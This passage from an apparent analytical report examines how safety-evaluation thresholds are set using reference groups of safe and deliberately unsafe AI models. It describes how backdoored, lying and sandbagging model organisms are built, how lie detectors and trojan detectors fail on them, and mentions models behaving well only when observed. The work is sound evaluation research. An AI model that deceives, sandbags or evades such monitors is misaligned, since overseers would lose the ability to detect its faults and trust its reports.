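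The advantages are also greatest for people who have the model weights. Khadangi and colleagues tested commercial products in modes such as "4 Fast Beta". A company can change or withdraw these modes at any time, and outside researchers then can't repeat the test on the same system.

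## Can deliberately built unsafe models stand in for real ones?

Evaluators will have trouble finding ten unsafe systems for a reference group. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that nobody has examples of highly capable models that lie strategically about their goals, which may be the cases people worry about most.

Waiting for such behaviour to appear during training may not help either. The evaluation team of TrojAI, a US government programme on hidden faults in AI models, tried to produce simulated agents that behaved well only while they were being observed. No agent learned this behaviour from rewards that favoured it, but the team could easily train it in directly (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*).

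Medical researchers have the same difficulty with rare conditions, so they sometimes recruit confirmed cases and healthy people separately, which is called a two-gate design. *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* includes a study of hearing tests for children starting school. The researchers felt they had to use this design, despite its poor reputation, because so few of the children had the condition.

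Evaluators can deliberately build unsafe AI models, so most unsafe reference groups consist of these "model organisms". A threshold based on them will work only if real unsafe models get similar scores.

### How to build a model organism

The usual method is to train an existing model on examples of the fault. Cooney and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

1. They wrote a system prompt that described the fault, when it should appear and what the model should say if anyone asked about it.
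2. They had another model write about 2,000 questions. Some should bring out the fault, and others were borderline cases that clarified when it should appear. They added ordinary trivia questions to limit the damage to the model's other abilities.
3. They ran the original model on these questions with the system prompt, and had another model make small edits to the responses so that they fitted the description better.
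4. They removed the system prompt and trained the original model on the edited responses, so that it would behave this way without instructions.

One of the resulting organisms treats every user as a woman. When asked to translate a user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses the grammatical forms a woman would use about herself. When asked whether it believes the user is male or female, it says it has no information about that.

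Other methods need much less data. Reese and colleagues describe one that edits a language model's weights directly so that a chosen phrase triggers a chosen response. It uses 15 ordinary examples and a poisoned version of each.

Evaluators can build as many deliberately unsafe models as their budget allows, and they know which fault they tried to give each one. But they also choose how strong the fault is, and they tend to discard models in which it is too weak to confirm. The remaining models may be much easier to detect than models that became unsafe by accident.

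### Spectrum bias

Doctors call this problem spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein, who didn't use the term, observed in 1978 that a study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* uses "spectrum effect" instead, because a test's accuracy really does vary between groups of patients. Many diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and tests make most of their mistakes on the cases in between.

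*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) estimated the size of the effect from 184 studies of 218 tests. Studies that compared people who had the disease with a separate group of healthy controls overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This measure of test performance is the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does.

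A threefold error in the odds ratio changes the error rates by less than a factor of three. At cutoff *c* in the running example, the odds that an unsafe system fails are 12 to 1 and the odds that a safe system fails are 1 to 12, so the odds ratio is about 145. If the true ratio were a third of that, and the two error rates were still equal, each would be 12.6% instead of 7.7%.

The effect can also be much larger. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, which were 14 times as accurate in studies of patients with symptoms as in studies of patients without them.

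Leaving out the difficult cases is enough to cause spectrum bias. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* rated all 57 studies with separate cases and controls as having a high risk of bias for this reason. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* deliberately created this bias by deleting 241 borderline results from a random sample of the population and keeping the 615 clear ones. If we drop every reference system that scored between 12 and 20 from the running example, the false-fail rate at *c* falls from 7.7% to 0.9% and the false-pass rate falls to 4.1%, even though the test itself is no better.

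The closest parallel to a deliberately built unsafe model is a volunteer who takes a drug so that examiners can try to spot its effects. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes one such laboratory study, by Bigelow. For every drug tested at more than one dose, the examiners were less accurate at the lower dose. Bigelow highlighted the results for doses three and six times the usual prescription level. People who drive after an ordinary dose would be harder to spot.

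Not every review finds such an effect. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* removed four studies that used separate control groups and concluded that the test's accuracy didn't materially change. But only five studies remained, and the 95% confidence interval for their diagnostic odds ratio ran from 69 to 1,130, so the review could easily have missed a threefold difference.

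Suppose the reference groups in the running example consist of clear-cut cases, and that real candidates are closer together:

| | Reference systems | Real candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe: mean and standard deviation | 10 and 4 | 12 and 5 |
| Unsafe: mean and standard deviation | 30 and 10 | 22 and 8 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Safe systems that fail at 15.7 | 7.7% | 23% |
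| Unsafe systems that pass at 15.7 | 7.7% | 22% |

The equal-error point for the real candidates is 15.8, so the threshold is almost exactly right and only its claimed error rates are wrong. The threshold is this close because the errors in the two groups shift it in opposite directions. If the safe group were realistic and only the organisms were exaggerated, the correct equal-error point would be 14.0, and the candidate with 14% would be exactly at that point.

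### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI is an example of a well-funded programme building reference groups on a large scale. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency for the US intelligence community, started it in 2020. The programme was designed for a buyer who receives a finished model from someone else and wants to know whether it contains a trojan, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. For example, a trojan in a model that screens network traffic could let attackers through whenever their traffic contained a certain pattern.

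The evaluators built 19,264 models in 27 sets, and about half of the models had trojans. The largest set contained 2,664 models and the smallest 23. The sets for large language models were among the smallest and together contained only 194 models, or 1% of the total, because such models are expensive to train.

#### How the programme scored detectors

Research teams received some of the models in each set and used them to develop detectors. The evaluators kept the rest on their own computers and tested the detectors on them. At first they scored each detector mainly by cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. If a detector assigns a 90% chance of a trojan to a clean model, *p* is 0.1 and the penalty is 2.3, rising to 6.9 if it assigns 99.9%.

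The early detectors often put models on the correct side of 50%, but their probabilities were badly calibrated. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones. The programme eventually switched to scoring detectors by the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

Scoring detectors by area under the ROC curve and cross-entropy was a sensible way to compare research methods, but it removed the question of where to put the threshold. One team's detector classified models using statistics of their weights, such as the average and spread. In one round on malware, it had an area of 0.72, so it ranked the models better than chance. But its cross-entropy was 0.97, where lower is better, and assigning 50% to every model would have given 0.69. A buyer who applied a threshold to the detector's probabilities could easily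 have been misled.

#### Overfitting

Teams could submit a new detector about every 12 hours. By keeping whatever changes improved their score, they could gradually fit a detector to the hidden test models. The evaluators therefore held back a third group of models in most sets to check for overfitting, but none of the sets of large language models had one.

Small sets also make overfitting more likely. In a round from April 2024, teams had 12 language models to learn from. If six of them had trojans, a statistic unrelated to trojans would have a 1 in 462 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. A team that tried 1,000 such statistics would expect about two to do so by luck. Evaluators who compare many safety scores on a handful of organisms face the same risk.

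#### Poor transfer

Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works for one kind of AI often fails for another, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new domain. Results varied even within one domain. The weight-statistics detector had an area of 0.99 in two malware rounds and 0.72 in the third. The evaluators also tried an existing detector on models that classify Android apps. It had an area of 0.87 across all the trojans but only 0.62 for those made with one method. A team that had built its unsafe group without that method would not have seen the weakness.

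In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) had already criticised detectors trained on clean and poisoned models for generalising poorly to models that other people built. They created 3,460 image classifiers, about half of them with trojans, and looked for a property that didn't depend on the details of the attack. Their detector shifts a set of ordinary images slightly in one direction and counts how many the model then misclassifies. Models with trojans make more mistakes, so a threshold on this error rate separates the two groups.

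How the evaluators built a model also affected how easily detectors could catch it. If they added a trojan to a published model, a detector could compare the result with the original and look for odd changes. Models trained from scratch had no original to compare against, so they were much harder to catch by examining the weights. Model organisms made by fine-tuning a well-known model may be easy to catch for the same reason, and catching them would be little evidence that a detector can find faults that arise during a model's original training.

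#### Clean models that set off alarms

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A badly trained model that consistently misclassifies one kind of image can look as though it has a trojan. Models also pick up shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can sometimes exploit these "natural trojans" just like planted ones, so an alarm about them isn't clearly false.

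The evaluators responded by training the clean models to be as accurate as possible and to resist inputs designed to fool them. They also set minimum standards for accuracy. This helped ensure that detectors were finding trojans and not ordinary mistakes, but it also made the clean models more accurate and harder to fool than most models a buyer would receive. A threshold chosen with these models would probably cause more false alarms in practice than the programme measured.

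### The lie-detector study

Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that catch one kind of model deliberately built to lie also catch another kind. Their detectors classify individual answers rather than whole systems like the candidate in the running example, but the problem of choosing a threshold is the same. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false.

The first kind of liar was a model told to lie. Cooney and colleagues gave 31 models trivia questions, with one system prompt encouraging honesty and another encouraging lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the answer. The prompts covered a range of motives, including pressure and role-play, and half of the lying prompts told the model to stick to its lie if challenged.

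The second kind consisted of 13 organisms trained to have a hidden fault and deny it. The seven faults included inventing citations and deliberately doing badly at maths in English. The researchers trained each fault into two closely related models, but left out one of the resulting organisms because it didn't lie consistently enough.

They compared four detectors:

- **The chain-of-thought judge** is another language model that reads the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
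- **The Apollo probe** reads the model's internal activations while it gives its answer.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe**, which is new in this study, reads the activations when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied.
- **The unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation, and measures how strongly the model leans towards each answer.

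For the last three detectors, the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of a model's responses to ordinary requests. This resembles Jacobson and Truax's cutoff *b*, because it uses only the group that should pass. The results below are medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Area under the curve, instructed lies | Area under the curve, trained lies |
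| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If these detectors still flagged only 1% of honest answers, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that it caught about 5% of the trained lies. The Did-You-Lie probe would have caught about 31%, and the unrelated questions about 1%.

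The exact size of the drops is uncertain. Cooney and colleagues say they compare the organisms with instructed lying on the same two underlying models. Their separate instructed-lying results for those models are 0.84 and 0.95 for the Apollo probe, 0.88 and 0.93 for the Did-You-Lie probe, and 0.76 and 0.80 for the unrelated questions, which don't match the medians of 0.85, 0.81 and 0.85. With either set of figures, all three detectors did much worse on the organisms.

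The two probes had the same area under the curve on trained lies, 0.75, but very different balanced accuracies. With normally distributed scores and equal standard deviations, an area of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe came close to that, while the Apollo probe was barely better than guessing. So the Apollo probe's scores still contained useful information about the trained lies, but its threshold was in the wrong place to use it. (This comparison is rough, because each figure is a median across several organisms.)

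Training caused only part of the drop. The researchers also told an ordinary model, with no special training, to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions already scored close to chance on these lies, at 0.50 and 0.51, apparently because this kind of lie differs from a false answer to a trivia question. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85, so its lower accuracy on the trained version probably comes from the training.

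The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, far better than the other detectors. But the researchers had used the models' written reasoning to confirm that the organisms knew they were lying, and they discarded answers where the reasoning didn't show this. The judge read the same reasoning, which gave it an advantage, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. This is another case of labels that aren't independent of the test. The judge also depends on written reasoning. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, the judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.53, even on instructed lies.

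### Are the organisms really lying?

A model trained to claim that the sky is green might still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. But it might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the words as a reflex. A lie detector that doesn't flag the claim in either of those cases is correct, but anyone who labelled the model a liar will count the result as an error.

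Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For three families, the creators had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One of these three is a set of models that do badly on tests unless they receive a password, and its creators said the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). Hollinsworth and colleagues raised a similar doubt about one model organism in their study of sabotage and lying.

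For three more families, the creators had some evidence of belief, but a learned reflex could also explain that evidence. One was a model that gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Its creators never included the word in the training data, which suggests that the model inferred the word. But the model could have learned which hints to give without representing the word at all.

The best evidence was for the remaining family, models that assume the user's gender, and even that was mixed. Cooney and colleagues asked these models new questions in which gender mattered only indirectly. An earlier organism trained to believe that users are men treated them as men in 49% of cases, while one trained to believe that users are women did so in 23%. The new organisms built on one underlying model assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases, and those built on the other did so in 78%.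 A perfect score isn't possible because a model can often answer such questions sensibly without using its belief about the user.

Many existing model organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. The original model, with no added fault, wrongly confessed to 4 of 22 items about hidden objectives and similar matters. One model organism based on it falsely said that it had a secret objective to take over the world, then denied having a secret objective, although it had a different one.

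Labels can also be wrong when a model lies because of pressure, not because it was trained to. One dataset contains cases where a model answers a dangerous science question correctly in a harmless context and wrongly in a harmful one. An AI reviewer disagreed with 34% of the labels on the supposed lies and 13% of those on the honest answers. The reviewer could be wrong in some cases, but people who spot-checked the questions behind the dataset found a similarly high error rate in them.

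Model organisms wrongly labelled unsafe distort a threshold in the same way as unsafe systems in the safe group. If a third of the "lies" in the unsafe group are sincere mistakes, a good lie detector will give them low scores. Evaluators who lower the threshold to catch them will flag many honest answers, while those who leave it alone will count them as missed lies and underestimate the detector.

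To show that a model organism is lying, its builders need a way to find out what it really believes, which is already a kind of lie detection. The reference group can therefore include only organisms whose lies are detectable in at least one setting. This excludes the most dangerous liar, which would be one whose beliefs nobody could detect in any setting.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the threshold of an earlier, widely cited detector. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the method behind the Apollo probe in 2025 and reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by following the published code where it appeared to differ from the method described in the paper.

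The probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) in a response, and the response's score is the average over its tokens. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary responses should be the level that only 1% of their averages exceed. But the code pooled the tokens from all those responses and used the level that 1% of the token scores exceeded. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught on the role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

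The probe didn't change, so the corrected threshold must be higher, and the original one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. The mistake can make the threshold too low if short responses tend to score high, though one would expect the opposite because averages usually vary less than individual scores. Suppose 95 of 100 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each and low scores, while the other five have 10 tokens each and high scores. The high-scoring tokens are only 0.3% of the total, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed will be below all of them and will flag at least 5% of the responses.

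Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that small choices, such as which layer of the model the probe reads, could greatly change the share of lies it catches. Very strict thresholds depend on the few most extreme scores, so any change to how evaluators calculate those scores can move the threshold a long way. Evaluators can catch a misplaced threshold by applying it to a new set of ordinary responses and counting how many it flags.

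### The training recipe changes the result

Two model organisms can have the same fault to the same degree and still behave very differently otherwise. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, compared two small models that both showed a planted quirk about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself over and over.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier projects. All had measured how often the target behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported how well the model could still hold a conversation. They propose checking whether a model organism retains the original model's knowledge, converses as well and reasons in a similar style. They also check whether its internal activations reveal what it was trained to do.

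In one published suite, researchers compared two ways of training such models. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer one response to another. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train 80 models to follow a hidden rule about decisions such as whether to buy a car. On a measure of how natural their reasoning looked, these models scored only 47% as well as the model they were built from. Retraining them with DPO largely fixed this. Before retraining, one model had learned to reply only "yes" or "no", even when asked to explain, which made it harder to investigate in a way that had nothing to do with the hidden rule.

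Wang and colleagues also built medical models with planted biases, such as prescribing lower doses to Asian patients. DPO preserved more medical knowledge than supervised fine-tuning for all three biases. Other researchers had recommended adding ordinary conversations to the training data to make deliberately built models less artificial. Doing so here made the models' reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons. In one case, the models had picked up the bullet points that were common in the added data.

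These differences were associated with how much an investigator could find out. Across 19 organisms in another published suite, a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words revealed more about the planted quirk in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Among the medical models, those with a racial bias also revealed more if they had kept more medical knowledge, but those with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their ability to chat. Wang and colleagues stress that these are only correlations, so they don't show that damage to a model causes the difference.

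Some of a deliberately built unsafe model's score may come from damage done in training and not from the intended fault, which can move the threshold up or down. Suppose clumsy training adds 5 points to the unsafe group's average score in the running example, because the damaged models have also lost the ability to refuse. The cutoff *c* rises from 15.7 to 17.1, and a candidate scoring 16% now passes. Damage could also lower the scores if the models produce gibberish that graders count as harmless. An average 5 points lower would reduce *c* to 14.3.

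Evaluators can estimate this effect by training other copies of the same models in the same way, but on harmless material. If these copies also score worse than the originals, the test is partly measuring the side effects of training.

### Organisms as positive controls

The best defence of model organisms is that they can expose a faulty test even if they differ from real unsafe models in some respects. A laboratory that tests water for lead will also test a sample with lead added, called a positive control. If the instrument misses the added lead, the laboratory doesn't trust its other results. Similarly, if a model trained to sabotage code passes a safety test, evaluators shouldn't rely on that test to rule out sabotage in other models.

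This argument is sound within limits, and the lie-detector study illustrates it. Someone who had seen only the results on instructed lies might have trusted the Apollo probe, but it failed almost completely on the trained organisms. That is a strong reason not to rely on it to show that a model isn't hiding something.

But a missed organism counts against a test only if the organism really has the fault, which is why it is important to check its beliefs so carefully. The organism must also have the abilities the test relies on. A test that asks a model to explain its decisions will fail on an organism that can only answer "yes" or "no", though it might work well on a normal model. Some organisms may also be harder to catch than real unsafe models. One family of organisms was trained specifically not to confess, whereas a model that acquired a fault by accident might admit it when asked.

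A test should at least catch every organism, but meeting that requirement gives little guidance on where to set the threshold. Suppose ten organisms in the running example all score above 25, and all the safe systems score below 18. Any threshold from 18 to 25 separates the two groups perfectly. But if real unsafe systems have a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 8, as in the earlier table, 31% of them would pass at a threshold of 18 and 65% at a threshold of 25.

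Evaluators cannot be sure that a planted fault will affect a test in the same way as a natural one, which is another limit of the comparison with lead. Lead in the control sample is the same substance as lead in a river, so a chemist who knows how the instrument responds to one knows how it will respond to the other.

Weaker organisms would make the check more informative, just as low doses did in the drug study. Wang and colleagues describe a convenient way to make them. They average the weights of the organism and the original model:

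merged weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × organism's weights

With *q* at 1, the result is the full organism, and with *q* at 0 it is the original model. Wang and colleagues use this to repair damage, but evaluators could also use it to make a series of organisms with weaker and weaker faults and find the weakest one the test still detects. They would need to measure the fault at each step, because it doesn't fade evenly. In one organism with a bias about patients' age, biased answers were as common at a *q* of 0.8 as at 1, and fell below the researchers' minimum only at 0.6 and lower.

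Another improvement is to have one team build model organisms meant to evade the test while another team tries to catch them. Cooney and colleagues didn't do this but describe it as an important next step. Their weaker hope for lie detectors is that they will be useful in a wider investigation, which is still plausible after their study. Their stronger hope is that a detector could support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal". They conclude that current methods are nowhere near supporting such a claim.

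Organisms are probably better for checking a threshold than for setting one. Any exaggeration in their faults makes a threshold based on them more lenient, as when *c* came out at 15.7 instead of 14.0. If the threshold is based on the safe group instead, exaggerated organisms can still make the test look better than it is, but they can't change the threshold. Cooney and colleagues took this approach for the three detectors that don't read written reasoning, setting thresholds from ordinary responses and using the organisms to measure how badly those thresholds worked on trained lies.

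## Do thresholds tied to reference models hold as models change?

AILuminate, the main scheme for grading the safety of chatbots, compares each system with a single reference score and uses no unsafe models at all. It comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds AI benchmarks. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0. Evaluators send the system prompts designed to draw harmful responses in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Specialised AI models then judge the responses, and the score is the percentage that violate a written standard. Dividing this score by the reference system's score gives a ratio, which determines the grade:

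| Grade | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the standard |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio above 0.5 and below 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio of at least 1.5 and below 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to help non-specialists make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy or release a system. A buyer who accepts only systems graded Good or better is using a threshold of 1.5 times the reference score.

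### How MLCommons chose the reference

For the trial version in 2024, MLCommons considered dozens of ways to turn percentages into grades. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain the main options in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. Fixed cutoffs, such as 25% for "high risk", are easy to understand, but nobody had the evidence to set them. Ranking systems against one another is easy to calculate, but it penalises safe systems that rank low, and the results depend on how many systems the evaluators test. Comparing systems with a reference model sets a standard that existing systems can meet and lets the cutoff differ between hazards. MLCommons combined a reference model with one fixed cutoff of 0.1%.

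For the trial version, MLCommons picked three candidate reference models for their general ability, not their safety. The worst of the three on each hazard served as the reference for that hazard. The reference's violation rate was 0.3% for weapons of mass destruction and 3.0% for sex-related crimes, so a system with a 1% rate on both would have earned the second-worst grade for weapons and the second-best for sex-related crimes. A stricter standard for weapons is sensible, but this one came from how the three models happened to behave, not from any estimate of harm.

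Version 1.0 bases its reference score on "accessible" systems, which have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The reference is the second-best score in this class, both overall and for each hazard, so at least two accessible systems will always earn a grade of Good or better.

A companion test, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), covers jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. It again uses the second-best accessible system as the reference, judged on ordinary prompts without any attack. It raised the size limit to 31 billion parameters, but only three of the eight systems tested were accessible.

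The second-best score depends heavily on how many systems are compared. If accessible systems scored like the safe group in the running example, the second-best of three would average 10%, while the second-best of 20 would average about 4.4%. The candidate's 14% would give a ratio of 1.4 and a grade of Good with three systems, but a ratio of 3.2 and a grade of Poor with 20. Vidgen and colleagues objected to ranking because of this kind of dependence, and the later versions of the reference have the same problem.

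Chance also affected the choice in 2026. Maple and colleagues picked ten popular models from one hosting company's catalogue, and two dropped out when the company changed what it offered. The target had been five models in each size class, so the missing two were probably both accessible. Adding a system to the pool can only lower the second-best score or leave it unchanged, so losing two can only have made the grades more lenient or left them alone. The same applies to Gemma 4 31B, which Maple and colleagues list as a large system although their definition of accessible includes models of 31 billion parameters. (Its exact count may be slightly higher.)

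### What one reference score can't show

A ratio can rank systems, but it can't show how often unsafe systems will pass or safe ones will fail. Suppose the reference score in the running example is 10%, so that anything below 15% earns at least a Good. This threshold fails 10.6% of the safe group and passes 6.7% of the unsafe group. If the unsafe group had a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, the same threshold would pass 15.9% of it. Every candidate would get the same grade in both cases, so an evaluator could detect the difference only by testing unsafe systems.

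The reference system may itself be unsafe, since it is just the second-best of those available. A rating of "Good" means only that a system violates the standard about as often as the reference system does.

Combining the hazards can hide a serious weakness. In the trial version, a system's overall grade was its worst grade on any hazard, whereas version 1.0 calculates the overall grade from all the responses together. Suppose the reference has a violation rate of 1% on each of 12 equally large hazards, and a system has a rate of 0.5% on eleven of them and 6% on the twelfth. The system's overall rate is 0.96%, which earns a grade of Good, although its rate on one hazard is six times the reference's. The trial version would have given it the lowest grade. Version 1.0 does publish a grade for each hazard, so a careful buyer would notice the weakness.

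### How precise is the ratio?

Suppose a system gives 30 unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts and the reference system gives 20, or 3% against 2%. The ratio is exactly 1.5, so the grade is Fair. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of the ratio is

√(1/30 − 1/1,000 + 1/20 − 1/1,000) = 0.285

The 95% interval runs from 1.5 × e^(−1.96 × 0.285) to 1.5 × e^(1.96 × 0.285), or about 0.9 to 2.6. It covers much of the range for both Good and Fair. With one fewer unsafe response, the system would have earned a Good.

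A thousand prompts is realistic for a single hazard. According to Maple and colleagues, AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, of which about 12,000 are public and the rest are secret. If the secret prompts are spread evenly over the 12 hazards, each hazard has about 1,000. The overall grade uses all of them, and with 12,000 prompts the same two percentages would give an interval of about 1.3 to 1.8. (These intervals treat the two systems' errors as independent. Both systems answer the same prompts, so some of the error should cancel out.)

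The jailbreak test is much smaller, with 24 original prompts for each hazard. Before any attack, the eight systems together gave 3 unsafe responses out of 192 to the violent crime prompts, which is the reported rate of 1.56%. For a single system, one response changes the rate by 4.2 percentage points. Maple and colleagues decided not to publish individual systems' results for each hazard until they can report margins of error.

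The fixed cutoff for Excellent is also hard to check. A system with a true violation rate of 0.2% has about a 41% chance of giving at most one unsafe response to 1,000 prompts and so earning an Excellent on that hazard.

Ghosh and colleagues think the largest source of error is the AI evaluator that judges the responses. They tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. They argue that this bias has much less effect on grades because the reference score contains it too. This is partly right, but false alarms also pull the ratio towards 1. Suppose the true violation rates are 6% for a system and 2% for the reference, giving a ratio of 3 and a grade of Poor. If the evaluator caught every unsafe response but also flagged 5% of safe ones, the measured rates would be 10.7% and 6.9%. The ratio would fall to 1.55, and the grade would rise to Fair. No system could earn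 an Excellent from this evaluator, because even one that never responded unsafely would have a measured violation rate of 5%.

The jailbreak test's evaluator made more mistakes than that. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it had flagged safe responses at that rate across the whole benchmark, the average violation rate would have been at least 37.9%, but the reported averages were 11.1% without attacks and 18.7% with them. The evaluator must have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than in the human-labelled sample, so that sample is a poor guide to how accurate the benchmark's grades are.

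### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also ties a safety decision to a reference model. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The code requires a full risk assessment before a company puts one of the most advanced models on the market, though a company can skip parts of this work under the "similarly safe or safer" rule described earlier.

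The new model's capability scores must be no higher than those of a safe reference model, within a negligible margin. The reference can be a suitable model released before the safety chapter came out in July 2025, or a newer one that has passed a full assessment.

Independent evaluation is the main requirement the company can skip. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what outside evaluators would otherwise receive, including access to the model's internal activations and written reasoning. A company that can't find outside evaluators after reasonable efforts can also go without them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company with a similarly safe model also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and its report on the model.

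This rule works better than a comparison of violation rates would as models improve, because a new model that is better at dangerous tasks than the reference can't qualify, even if it refuses to do them. According to *AI Act Documents*, the most advanced models in the EU when the chapter came out included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three meet the condition on release date, but a clearly more capable model would need the full assessment. The exemption is therefore likely to be most useful for smaller or cheaper models.

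Showing that a difference is negligible takes a lot of data. Suppose the new model and the reference each complete 2% of the tasks in a test of dangerous capabilities. To show with 95% confidence that the new model's true rate is at most half a percentage point higher, each model would have to attempt about 4,200 tasks. Demanding tests are often far smaller. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview each had only ten runs at the simulated corporate network attack described earlier. A model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, so finding no difference in so few runs doesn't show that the models are similar.

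Small margins can also add up. If each model could serve as the reference for the next, and each scored half a point higher than the last, the sixth successor would be three points above the original without breaking the rule. Requiring a full assessment for newer reference models should limit this drift.

The code gives companies six months to respond when a reference model loses its safe status. That could be too little time if many models share one reference. At 20 business days per evaluation, one outside team would need 200 business days to examine ten models, but six months has only about 130.

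### Developers' capability thresholds

The leading developers' own thresholds don't come from reference groups. They describe what a model must be able to do before the company needs stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compare three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks as of July 2026:

- **OpenAI** has two. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
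- **Google DeepMind** has one, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".
- **Anthropic** has none. An earlier version of its policy described the dangerous abilities but said that the exact threshold was unclear, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category.

Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. But a model could reach High without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI's is based on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's is based on how much harm would follow. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

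Thresholds like these don't move when other companies' models become safer. A model that can automate a whole attack can still do so after a competitor releases a better-behaved one. This is an advantage over a ratio, although the company still has to decide which test results count as reaching the threshold. Companies often use private tests, so outsiders can't easily check those decisions.

Companies can also rewrite their thresholds, as Anthropic did. And any threshold based on added harm needs a baseline, which can become outdated like a reference group. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's two thresholds don't specify a comparison, though its risk assessments also consider "marginal risk", which depends on what other developers have already done. If each of five successive models adds 10 units of expected harm and the limit is 20, the third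 model exceeds the limit when compared with a world without generative AI, but no model exceeds it when compared only with the previous one.

Anterola and colleagues propose a different kind of threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. An evaluator would measure the usual rate of AI progress over time and check whether a new model breaks that trend. Here too, the result depends on how the evaluator updates the baseline. If the evaluator includes each acceleration in the usual trend, the next one will stand out less.

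### When the reference groups change

Suppose developers get better at training models, and the safe group in the running example improves to a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, while the unsafe group stays the same. Cutoff *c* becomes (2 × 30 + 10 × 5)/12, or about 9.2. A system that scores 12 passes under the old norms and fails under the new ones, although the system hasn't changed.

The unsafe group can change as well. If unsafe models become subtler, their mean might fall to 20 and their standard deviation to 6. The table shows each combination:

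| What has changed | Cutoff *c* | Both error rates at the new *c* | Unsafe systems that pass at the old 15.7 |
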